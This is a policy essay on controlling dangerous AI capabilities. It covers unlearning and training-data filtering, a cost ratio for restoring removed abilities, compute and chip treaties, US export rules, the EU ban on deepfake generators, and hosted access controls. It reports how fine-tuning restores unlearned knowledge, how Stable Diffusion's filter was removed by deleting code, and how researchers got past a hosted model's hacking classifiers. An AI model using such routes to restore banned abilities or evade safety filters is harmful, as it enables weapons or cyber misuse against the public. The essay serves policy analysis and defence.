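These tests suit a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and worries about what customers might ask. A state that breaks a treaty will have the weights, and Li and colleagues did not analyze attackers who can retrain the model. When they probed the activations of models treated with the earlier version, they recovered hardly any of the knowledge, which suggested that the method did more than hide it. But people have often restored removed abilities with little effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes robust removal as difficult so far.

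Developers can make removal last longer by using more computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers suppressed an ability in a model, damaged a copy of that model with random noise, and trained the copy on the suppressed model's answers. The copy relearned the general skills shown in those answers. More noise generally made the removal more durable but required more retraining, so a developer could choose between more durable removal and less retraining.

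Tests of unlearning have lagged behind advances in AI models. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still evaluated a new method on Zephyr-7B, using multiple-choice questions from WMDP and MMLU, whereas a treaty would apply to far stronger models.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A developer can instead filter its training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of worrying biological vocabulary, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program that assessed their content. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

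The effect was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

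The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times what models treated with the best methods applied after training could withstand. But the unfiltered model had been trained only until it scored about 50 per cent on the original biology test, not far above the score from always picking the longest answer, so there was not much knowledge to keep out.

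Anthropic obtained a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering lowered the score on weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, without a significant drop on general tests. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the share of real knowledge that remained was

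(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67,

so the filter removed about a third. By the same calculation, RMU left Zephyr-7B with only 16 per cent of its biology knowledge, which makes RMU look much better.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. They filtered individual words and word fragments out of the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had the same effect as a thirtyfold cut in computing power. The word-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

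Rathi and Radford then measured how much training it took to restore the medical ability. The model treated with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than the one with the strictest word filter, even though it started out considerably worse at medical text. An inspector who relied on test scores taken just after removal would have preferred the model whose ability was easier to restore.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that comes closer to destruction. During training, the developer steers the unwanted knowledge into a designated set of weights, which it can then remove. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, this method kept more of the wanted knowledge than data filtering did for the same amount of removal, but it used more computing power.

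All of these methods have to start before or during training, so Meta would have to retrain Llama 3.1 405B from the beginning to apply them. The owner of an existing model would in effect be replacing it, and could stay in business but would lose the money already spent on the original.

### How much would it cost to get the ability back?

The Chemical Weapons Convention asks for destruction that is "essentially irreversible". Nothing about AI weights is irreversible in that sense, but a treaty could ask how much of a head start the modified model gives its owner. One possible measure is

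R = (cost of restoring the ability) / (cost of acquiring it from scratch).

If R is close to 1, the owner is hardly better off than somebody who never had the ability, but if R is close to 0, removing the ability does little more than delay the owner.

Suppose training a model with a banned ability costs $100 million. If a team can restore the ability in an unlearned version for $20,000, R is 0.0002, and no government should treat that version as disarmed. If restoring it in a filtered version costs $20 million, R is 0.2. The filtered version still saves a cheat four-fifths of the cost, but the remaining work is large enough that other governments might notice it.

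Published results allow a rough calculation. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the attempts at restoration used up to 300 million tokens and the original training used 550 billion. The model was the same size throughout, so tokens are a fair stand-in for computing power:

R > (3 × 10⁸) / (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.0005.

The filtered models therefore passed a test with a threshold of about one two-thousandth of the original cost. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have passed at one hundredth. O'Brien and colleagues write that the amount is not very large in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to start such an attempt could afford to continue it. They think good data would be the greater obstacle, and point out that creating the WMDP questions and materials cost more than $200,000. The costs in R should therefore include expert work as well as computing power.

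Rathi and Radford also report the compute needed to restore a removed capability as a share of the original training compute. That share fell as models grew, for both RMU and filtering, but faster for RMU. A method that passes inspection on a small model could therefore fail on a large one, so inspectors would have to test the specific model a state wanted to keep.

Their estimate of R would also tend to be too high, because the true cost of restoration is that of the cheapest possible method, and testers only know the cheapest one they have found. This is the elicitation problem again, although the treaty's members could at least pay several independent teams to compete to find the cheapest method. The teams would be recreating a banned ability, so they would have to work at a sealed site. Testing with a harmless subject such as medicine would be safer, but governments would then have to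 assume that the result also applied to weapons.

The ratio also rises when training from scratch becomes less expensive, even though the unlearned model is no harder to restore. If better methods cut the cost of training from scratch from $100 million to $10 million, the model's R rises tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.002. A treaty would therefore need to set a minimum cost of restoration as well as a minimum ratio.

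### Proving that a developer ran the procedure

An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite research showing that training can produce the same weights with or without a particular record. They also assume that a company might pretend to unlearn, either to save computing costs or to keep its model's performance. They propose that the developer provide a short cryptographic proof of what it did, which an outsider can check much faster than repeating the whole calculation.

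The scheme has several parts:

1. The developer proves that it produced the model by running an agreed training procedure on a particular dataset.
2. When somebody asks it to delete a record, it proves that it updated the model with an agreed unlearning procedure and that the record is absent from the new dataset.
3. A chain of hashes links the successive updates, so that the developer cannot put the same record back unnoticed.

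Eisenhofer and colleagues built this method for simple statistical models and small neural networks that sort examples into two classes. It is unlikely to work soon for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

Even if it did, the proof would show only that the developer had followed the agreed procedure. If the parties had agreed on RMU, a flawless proof that the developer had run it would not make the ability any harder to restore. The proof also covers specific records, so a developer could delete one paper and keep another that teaches the same technique. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave open the case of a dishonest developer that re-adds a deleted record under a new identifier. They designed the scheme for people who want their own data removed, and a proof about records suits that purpose.

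Such proofs might be more useful for filtering. A developer could show that its training data had passed an approved filter, perhaps without handing over the data. That would matter to companies that guard their data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI did disclose that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model.

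But an approved filter may not work. Chen and colleagues added a second classifier that had performed best in their tests on artificial documents. When they used it on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered one.

### The original file and the remaining knowledge

Unlike draining a shell, unlearning can leave the original intact, because it can produce the modified model as a new file. The owner has to delete the original separately, and inspectors cannot rule out hidden copies. Having a lawful modified model would even help a state that kept a hidden copy, because the same chips, harness and trained staff could run the original.

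Some people who favour unlearning want to keep the original model. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. That is a sensible way to protect defensive research, but under a possession ban the original model would need an exemption.

A model might also work out what its developer removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it without the model. This is reassuring when one paper contains the answer, but less so when a stronger model could combine ten papers that a novice would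 not understand.

Filtering seems best suited to precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it worked for their biology questions, while other teams had less success using it to prevent toxic language. Filtering would probably work poorly against hacking too, because much of the skill is understanding software. Astra could not have learned about the unreported flaws it found in Chrome from any document, and a filter strict enough to prevent such discoveries might leave a model that programmers would not want.

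### What could an inspector accept?

An inspector should not accept unlearning applied to a finished model as equivalent to destroying the model, however badly the model then scores on weapons questions. Unlearning may still be worth requiring for models that companies host, since it makes misuse by customers harder while the companies keep the weights secure.

A replacement model trained on filtered data is a better candidate. The inspector would want to check the filtered data, or a proof about it, and watch the training. Independent teams would then have to try and fail to restore the banned ability within an agreed budget, set at a substantial share of the cost of building it from scratch. If the model passed, the inspector could reasonably certify that this file gave its owner little help towards the banned ability. The inspector would still have to trust the owner's claim to have deleted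 the earlier model, unless that model had never left a monitored site.

The certificate would also need an expiry date. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that testing a model is not enough to establish that knowledge has been removed when the surrounding system has its own stored information or when the developer later updates the model. A new search tool could supply the missing knowledge, and a routine update could accidentally teach it to the model again. Inspectors would have to repeat the restoration test after each major change, which developers of general models make every few months.

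## Can controls on inputs do what a ban on the capability cannot?

Deletion and unlearning both deal with a dangerous model after somebody has built it. Governments could instead control the inputs needed to build or run one, much as some now require DNA suppliers to screen orders. They have long used such controls against chemical and nuclear weapons. How well the controls work depends on whether the input is scarce, whether inspectors can count it, whether outsiders can see it, and whether anyone can make the weapon without it.

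### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. These roughly reflect how much industry uses each chemical and how relevant it is to chemical warfare, according to UK government inspection guidance (2016). Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no commercial use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that factories make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Schedule 2 falls between them.

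Sites that handle only small amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals do not have to declare them. The OPCW may carry out routine inspections only at sites above a higher threshold, usually about ten times the threshold for declaration. The table gives the yearly amounts, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UK government (2025).

| Group | Example | Declare above | Inspect above |
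|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Rest of Schedule 2A | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A Schedule 2 site cannot escape inspection by cutting production for a year. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists covers plants that exceeded the limit in any of the previous three years or are expected to exceed it in the next year.

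Inspectors can easily weigh these chemicals at a declared site, but many of them are not scarce, and a plant that makes an ingredient of nerve agents looks much like any other chemical plant. A chemist can also often make the same agent by another route, or make an unlisted one. The treaty therefore also covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals and could switch production. Of the 680 facilities that India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counted in 2023, 602 were of this general kind. The schedules support the general ban on chemical weapons but could not replace it.

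### Plutonium and enriched uranium

In practice, every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making plutonium takes reactors and reprocessing plants, and making highly enriched uranium takes enrichment plants, all of which are expensive and fairly hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps track of the material.

Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The figures allow for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

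Inspectors check a plant's records much as auditors check a bank's. If the plant starts the year with B kilograms, gains A, ships out R and ends with E, the unexplained difference is

U = B + A − R − E.

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured material should be zero, but no plant can measure its material perfectly. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without anyone being sure. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the IAEA's figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

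Without these controls, more states would probably have nuclear weapons, but the controls have not stopped every state determined to get them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it before its first test in 2006.

### Chips

Few organisations can make AI chips, as is true of nuclear material. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that the chips need. These figures come from the same draft agreement, which also notes that China is developing its own supply chain.

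Chips are also easy to count, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. How easy they are to find depends on how many are kept together. According to the draft's commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 probably are too, it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

| | Scheduled chemicals | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
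|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce?** | Often not | Yes | Few makers, but a large and growing stock |
| **Countable?** | By weight, at declared sites | By weight, with some error | Yes, one by one |
| **Visible?** | Plants look alike | Production usually is, stored material is not | Large sites are, small ones are not |
| **Necessary?** | Substitutes often exist | Yes | Yes, but in amounts that fall over time |

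Chips therefore do rather well on these questions, and much better than a file of weights would. But an owner who gives up the chips that trained a model can still keep the model, whereas a state that gives up its plutonium also gives up the bombs that contain it. Running the model does require chips, but far fewer than training it did, and almost any modern AI chips will do.

The plutonium threshold is also stable because it depends on physics, whereas the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as methods improve each year.

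### A draft treaty on computing power

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which applies these ideas to AI in detail. It contains a complete draft treaty with a commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its main decisions.

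Scher's team wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team believes that building it with anything like present methods could cause human extinction, so the draft's limits are stricter than most governments would consider for a treaty on, say, pathogens.

The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft limits computing power instead, and presumes that anyone who develops AI without permission and beyond the draft's training limits is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids the definition problem that a possession ban faces. An inspector would have to establish how much computing power a developer had used, but not what the model could do or what the developer wanted it for.

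The main limits concern training:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training is banned. Scher's team chose a level slightly below some of the strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. They did not expect a model trained within this limit to be dangerous with the methods of the time, and wanted a margin in case methods improved. Meta used 38 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B.
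- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, a developer must report the training run in advance and give the coalition's technical staff access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical staff may order a pause.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone may train a model without asking.

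A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By the team's count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many. People would go on running these models, but the limit is meant to stop anyone from changing them substantially. The coalition could make exceptions for safer uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the main limit.

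To enforce these rules, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The owners could keep the chips and use them remotely, but if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the site would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

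A limit of sixteen H100s would affect few individuals, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Lowering the limit would cover more people and make it harder to enforce, while raising it would let someone train a large model in secret.

How much could the owner of 16 chips do? If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time, then in a year they perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

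That is a fifth of the upper threshold, so reaching it would take about five years. Scher's team calculates two years, because it assumes that the chips are busy half the time and work with less precise numbers, which they can process about twice as fast. Either way, training a banned model from scratch on an unmonitored cluster would be slow.

The lower limits are less secure. Under the worked example's assumptions, the same 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²³ in about six months. Their owner could therefore carry out an unreported training run, or an illegally large modification of an old model, without owning enough chips to need monitoring. Scher's team acknowledges that a training run could go unreported in this way and thinks training at that scale is probably low-risk.

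Harmful fine-tuning may need far less. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens to try to restore dangerous knowledge to models with 6.9 billion weights, which comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about half an hour on the 16 chips. Models that had unlearned the knowledge after training gave way much sooner. Limits on computing power can stop someone from building a strong new model, but they cannot realistically stop someone from adapting a strong model that is already available.

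### Restricting research

Limits on chips would gradually lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher's team uses the older estimate that the computing required falls by a factor of three each year. They also worry about sudden advances that would give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the switch to transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips.

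The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models outside monitored sites or below the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient chips

A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance AI in general.

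Scher's team admits that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that if only chips were limited, AI could still improve through better methods. This argument seems right if the aim is to keep a capability out of reach for decades. If the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²³ in about a year and a half, and the 16-chip cluster could then train it in a year. Lowering the limit on chips would help for a while, but inspectors may already struggle to find groups of fewer than 100 chips.

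Enforcement would rely mainly on monitoring people. Governments would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, track where former AI researchers worked, interview them and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to track, but many more people have useful knowledge. About 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical training. The team concedes that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

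American law has some precedents for controlling information and software. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the government also treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules, but strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

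A ban on AI research would be broader than the nuclear one because it would restrict knowledge with many peaceful uses. Hydrogen bomb designs have few uses except making a bomb, but a method that halves the computing power needed to train a general model would help hospitals and small companies as much as anyone seeking superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects the exchange of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes, whereas the draft would punish people for publishing a peaceful discovery because of what others might build with it. Researchers would also have to guess where the boundary lay, and many would avoid lawful work near it. People who think extinction is a serious possibility may accept these restrictions. They would be much harder to justify in a treaty aimed at a narrower danger, such as help with known pathogens.

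### What if the dangerous model already exists?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. If someone has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by being run, limits on training come too late, and governments would have to control inference as well. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI research, since it could find better methods that make up for the shortage of chips.

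Controlling inference would be more invasive than controlling training. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange data very quickly, at least with the methods of 2025, so an inspector could prevent most large-scale training by connecting them with slow cables. People could still use the chips to run trained models, and blocking questions about weapons while allowing questions about vaccines would require somebody to examine what users asked. AI companies already do some monitoring, but Scher's team doubts that it is comprehensive.

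In August 2025 the team thought that running existing models (inference) would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so it focused the draft on training. But OpenAI and Anthropic already treat some of their models as having crossed danger thresholds for weapons-related abilities. If they are right, a treaty on these abilities would need to control inference from the start.

The draft's limit on chips would not do this. The trillion-weight model described earlier needs at least 13 H100s, so 16 could run it outside any monitored site. At two operations per weight for each token, those 16 chips could in theory produce about 3,200 tokens a second. The poisoner in the earlier example would have the desired million tokens in just over five minutes. Real speeds would be lower, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but even a hundredfold slowdown would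 delay the poisoner by less than a day.

### More reasoning, or more sites

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute more when it answers, or by giving it better software, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Neither counts towards a limit on training. A country could run thousands of copies of a legal model on chips in a declared data centre and connect them through a harness that makes them much more capable together. Inspectors would know how busy the chips were, but the draft would generally allow the work.

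Scher's team recognises that the growing role of inference could weaken the treaty if governments delay. Its proposed technical body would test models and watch for new prompting methods that bring out hidden abilities. The body could then tighten the training limits, but this would not remove abilities from models people already had.

Someone could also spread a training run across several small sites. Five sites with 16 H100s each would together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and the chips would cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices. This arrangement would break the draft's rules, which count chips that work on a task together as one group, even if they are in different cities. Inspectors would still have to notice that five apparently legal sites were working together.

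In practice, ordinary internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre, so chips waste time waiting for one another. Training across five sites would probably take well over a year. This difficulty offers real protection for now, but researchers can work on overcoming it, which is why the draft tries to ban that research. Slow connections hardly affect running many independent copies of a finished model, however.

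### The cost to everyone else

Most people who want to train a large model have no interest in weapons or superintelligence. The draft would let them keep using existing models, but it would prevent them from training better general-purpose ones, possibly for decades. Scher's team accepts that this would sacrifice useful technology and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

The chemical industry gets better terms than AI developers would under the draft. Factories may generally make as much of a Schedule 3 chemical as they can sell, as long as they declare it and admit inspectors, so the main burden of inspections is the time they take. The draft uses a similar arrangement for smaller training runs but caps the largest ones, which produce the most valuable products.

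Inspection would also put AI companies' trade secrets at greater risk. A developer would have to show its code and training data to international inspectors, including Chinese and American ones. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they could still remember what they saw. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this obstacle for widely used technologies.

If a country refuses, the draft starts with sanctions but allows sabotage and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. It requires countries that withdraw to give up their large groups of chips. The team thinks leaders who understood the danger would accept such terms, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist today.

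Many of these burdens would shrink if a treaty restricted only the largest training runs, perhaps those above 10²⁶ FLOP, and left research alone. It would affect far fewer developers. But as methods improved, a violator could use much smaller and less visible clusters, and the treaty would not cover strong models trained below the limit.

### The American restrictions

No such treaty exists, but the United States already tries to control who can use advanced chips. For several years it has restricted their sale to Chinese companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips.

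The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the US Commerce Department released on 16 November, is meant to close this route. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there.

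A data centre that already had the chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Officials will consider each application separately. Suppliers also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt from the rule on remote access.

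National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

This is about 47 times MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips. On the earlier assumptions, 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks and almost 10²⁵ in a year. A Chinese company could therefore rent slightly less than the threshold without a licence and train a model that the MIRI draft would ban. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, but a company might be able to rent from several data centres that share no work.

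The two limits have different purposes. The American rule is meant to keep rivals from training and running the most advanced models on American technology, while American companies remain free to train whatever they like. It resembles the export controls of the Cold War more than a treaty in which all sides accept the same limit. It may weaken a future treaty, because it gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, inspectors will have more factories to monitor, and there will be fewer bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

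The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had earlier advised companies that export law did not cover providing computing power as a service. The Bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, which suggests it may have doubted that it already had that authority.

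The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal includes the restriction on exporting model weights. The United States has thus tightened its control of the input while dropping a control on the finished model. The new rule does not prevent a Chinese company from downloading an open-weight model and running it on chips it already has.

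### Replacement or delay?

Controls on computing power could do more than a possession ban to prevent a capability that no model has yet, if reaching it takes a very large training run. Inspectors can count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments would not have to define the capability precisely, and if the controls worked, there would be no hidden copies to search for.

This protection lasts only while the required training run stays too large to hide. Restricting research might extend it, but that part of the MIRI draft would hinder ordinary science the most and has the weakest means of verification. If a government accepted limits on chips but rejected limits on research, the protection would likely end eventually, probably within years for capabilities that are just out of reach.

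Once somebody has trained the model, the chip limits still make it harder to serve millions of users or run a very large campaign in secret. They do little against a state or a well-funded group that wants to run one copy on a few chips. Governments would still have the same reasons to ban possession and the same difficulty finding the files.

Compute controls therefore delay the need for a possession ban, but only for capabilities that do not exist yet. They come too late for abilities that people can already get from an open-weight model. A delay of a few years could still be valuable, because it would give software companies time to fix flaws, vaccine developers time to prepare, and engineers time to build monitored data centres where someone could verifiably train and later delete a model.

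## Can a ban on providing access work between possession and use?

Limits on chips come too late for a model that already exists, and inspectors cannot find its hidden copies. Governments could instead let the developer keep the model but restrict how it gives others access. The mildest access ban would forbid only publishing the weights, so anyone could still use the model on the developer's servers. A stricter ban would reserve the whole model, or some of its functions, for approved users.

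Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company used both of the stricter arrangements for a single model in June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which has filters against hacking, while a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, for defending software.

### What hosting allows

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can check who is asking, monitor what they ask for and withdraw the service.

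Smaller AI systems called classifiers scan each exchange with Fable 5 for hacking tasks, and blocked requests go to an older model. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the classifiers. After researchers at Amazon found a way around them, Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

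A developer loses all of these controls once it publishes the weights. It cannot close the account of someone who runs a downloaded copy, see what they ask or install a better filter on that copy. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

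Identity checks are the weakest of the three controls. A criminal can steal a login, and a company may build the model into software that many other people use. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that their internal tools and automated agents may pass requests to a restricted model on behalf of staff who are not allowed to use it.

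An access ban would be easier to check than a possession ban in some respects. Publishing weights is visible, because people have to be able to find the file. Inspectors could also pose as customers to test whether a hosted service admits strangers or answers forbidden questions. But a government secretly giving the weights to an ally would be as hard to detect as a hidden copy.

### The European ban

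The European Union already bans supplying some AI systems without banning developing or possessing them. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits placing these systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material.

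Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, breaks the law if it intends the system to create the banned material. It also breaks the law if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification. An organisation that uses somebody else's system breaks the law only if it does so to create the material.

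The European rule on foreseeable outcomes covers general image models, which the British offence of making, possessing or supplying an abuse-image generator seems to leave out. A supply ban can use a much looser definition than a possession ban because a provider can add safeguards and go on selling. If Britain banned possession of every image model that could produce abuse images, owners would have to delete models that people mostly use lawfully.

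Open-weight image models are a difficult case because users can remove the safeguards. If a court decided that deleting a few lines of code was not a significant modification, publishing a capable image model might be illegal however good its original filters were. The European Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

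A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services. But nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank's count cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the missing regulators are a bad sign.

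The ban also covers only supply within the EU. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal to supply there. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, forbids transferring chemical weapons to anyone.

### An American order

The United States first tried to control the supply of weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so the control on a closed model would have lapsed once open-weight models caught up with it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

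By then, the Commerce Department had used a much broader power against a single company. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

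Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's filters, which turned out to be the one Amazon's researchers had found.

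Anthropic thought the danger was small. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them completed it. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if the result is right, the order withheld very little from an attacker who could use another model. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model, according to S&P Global.

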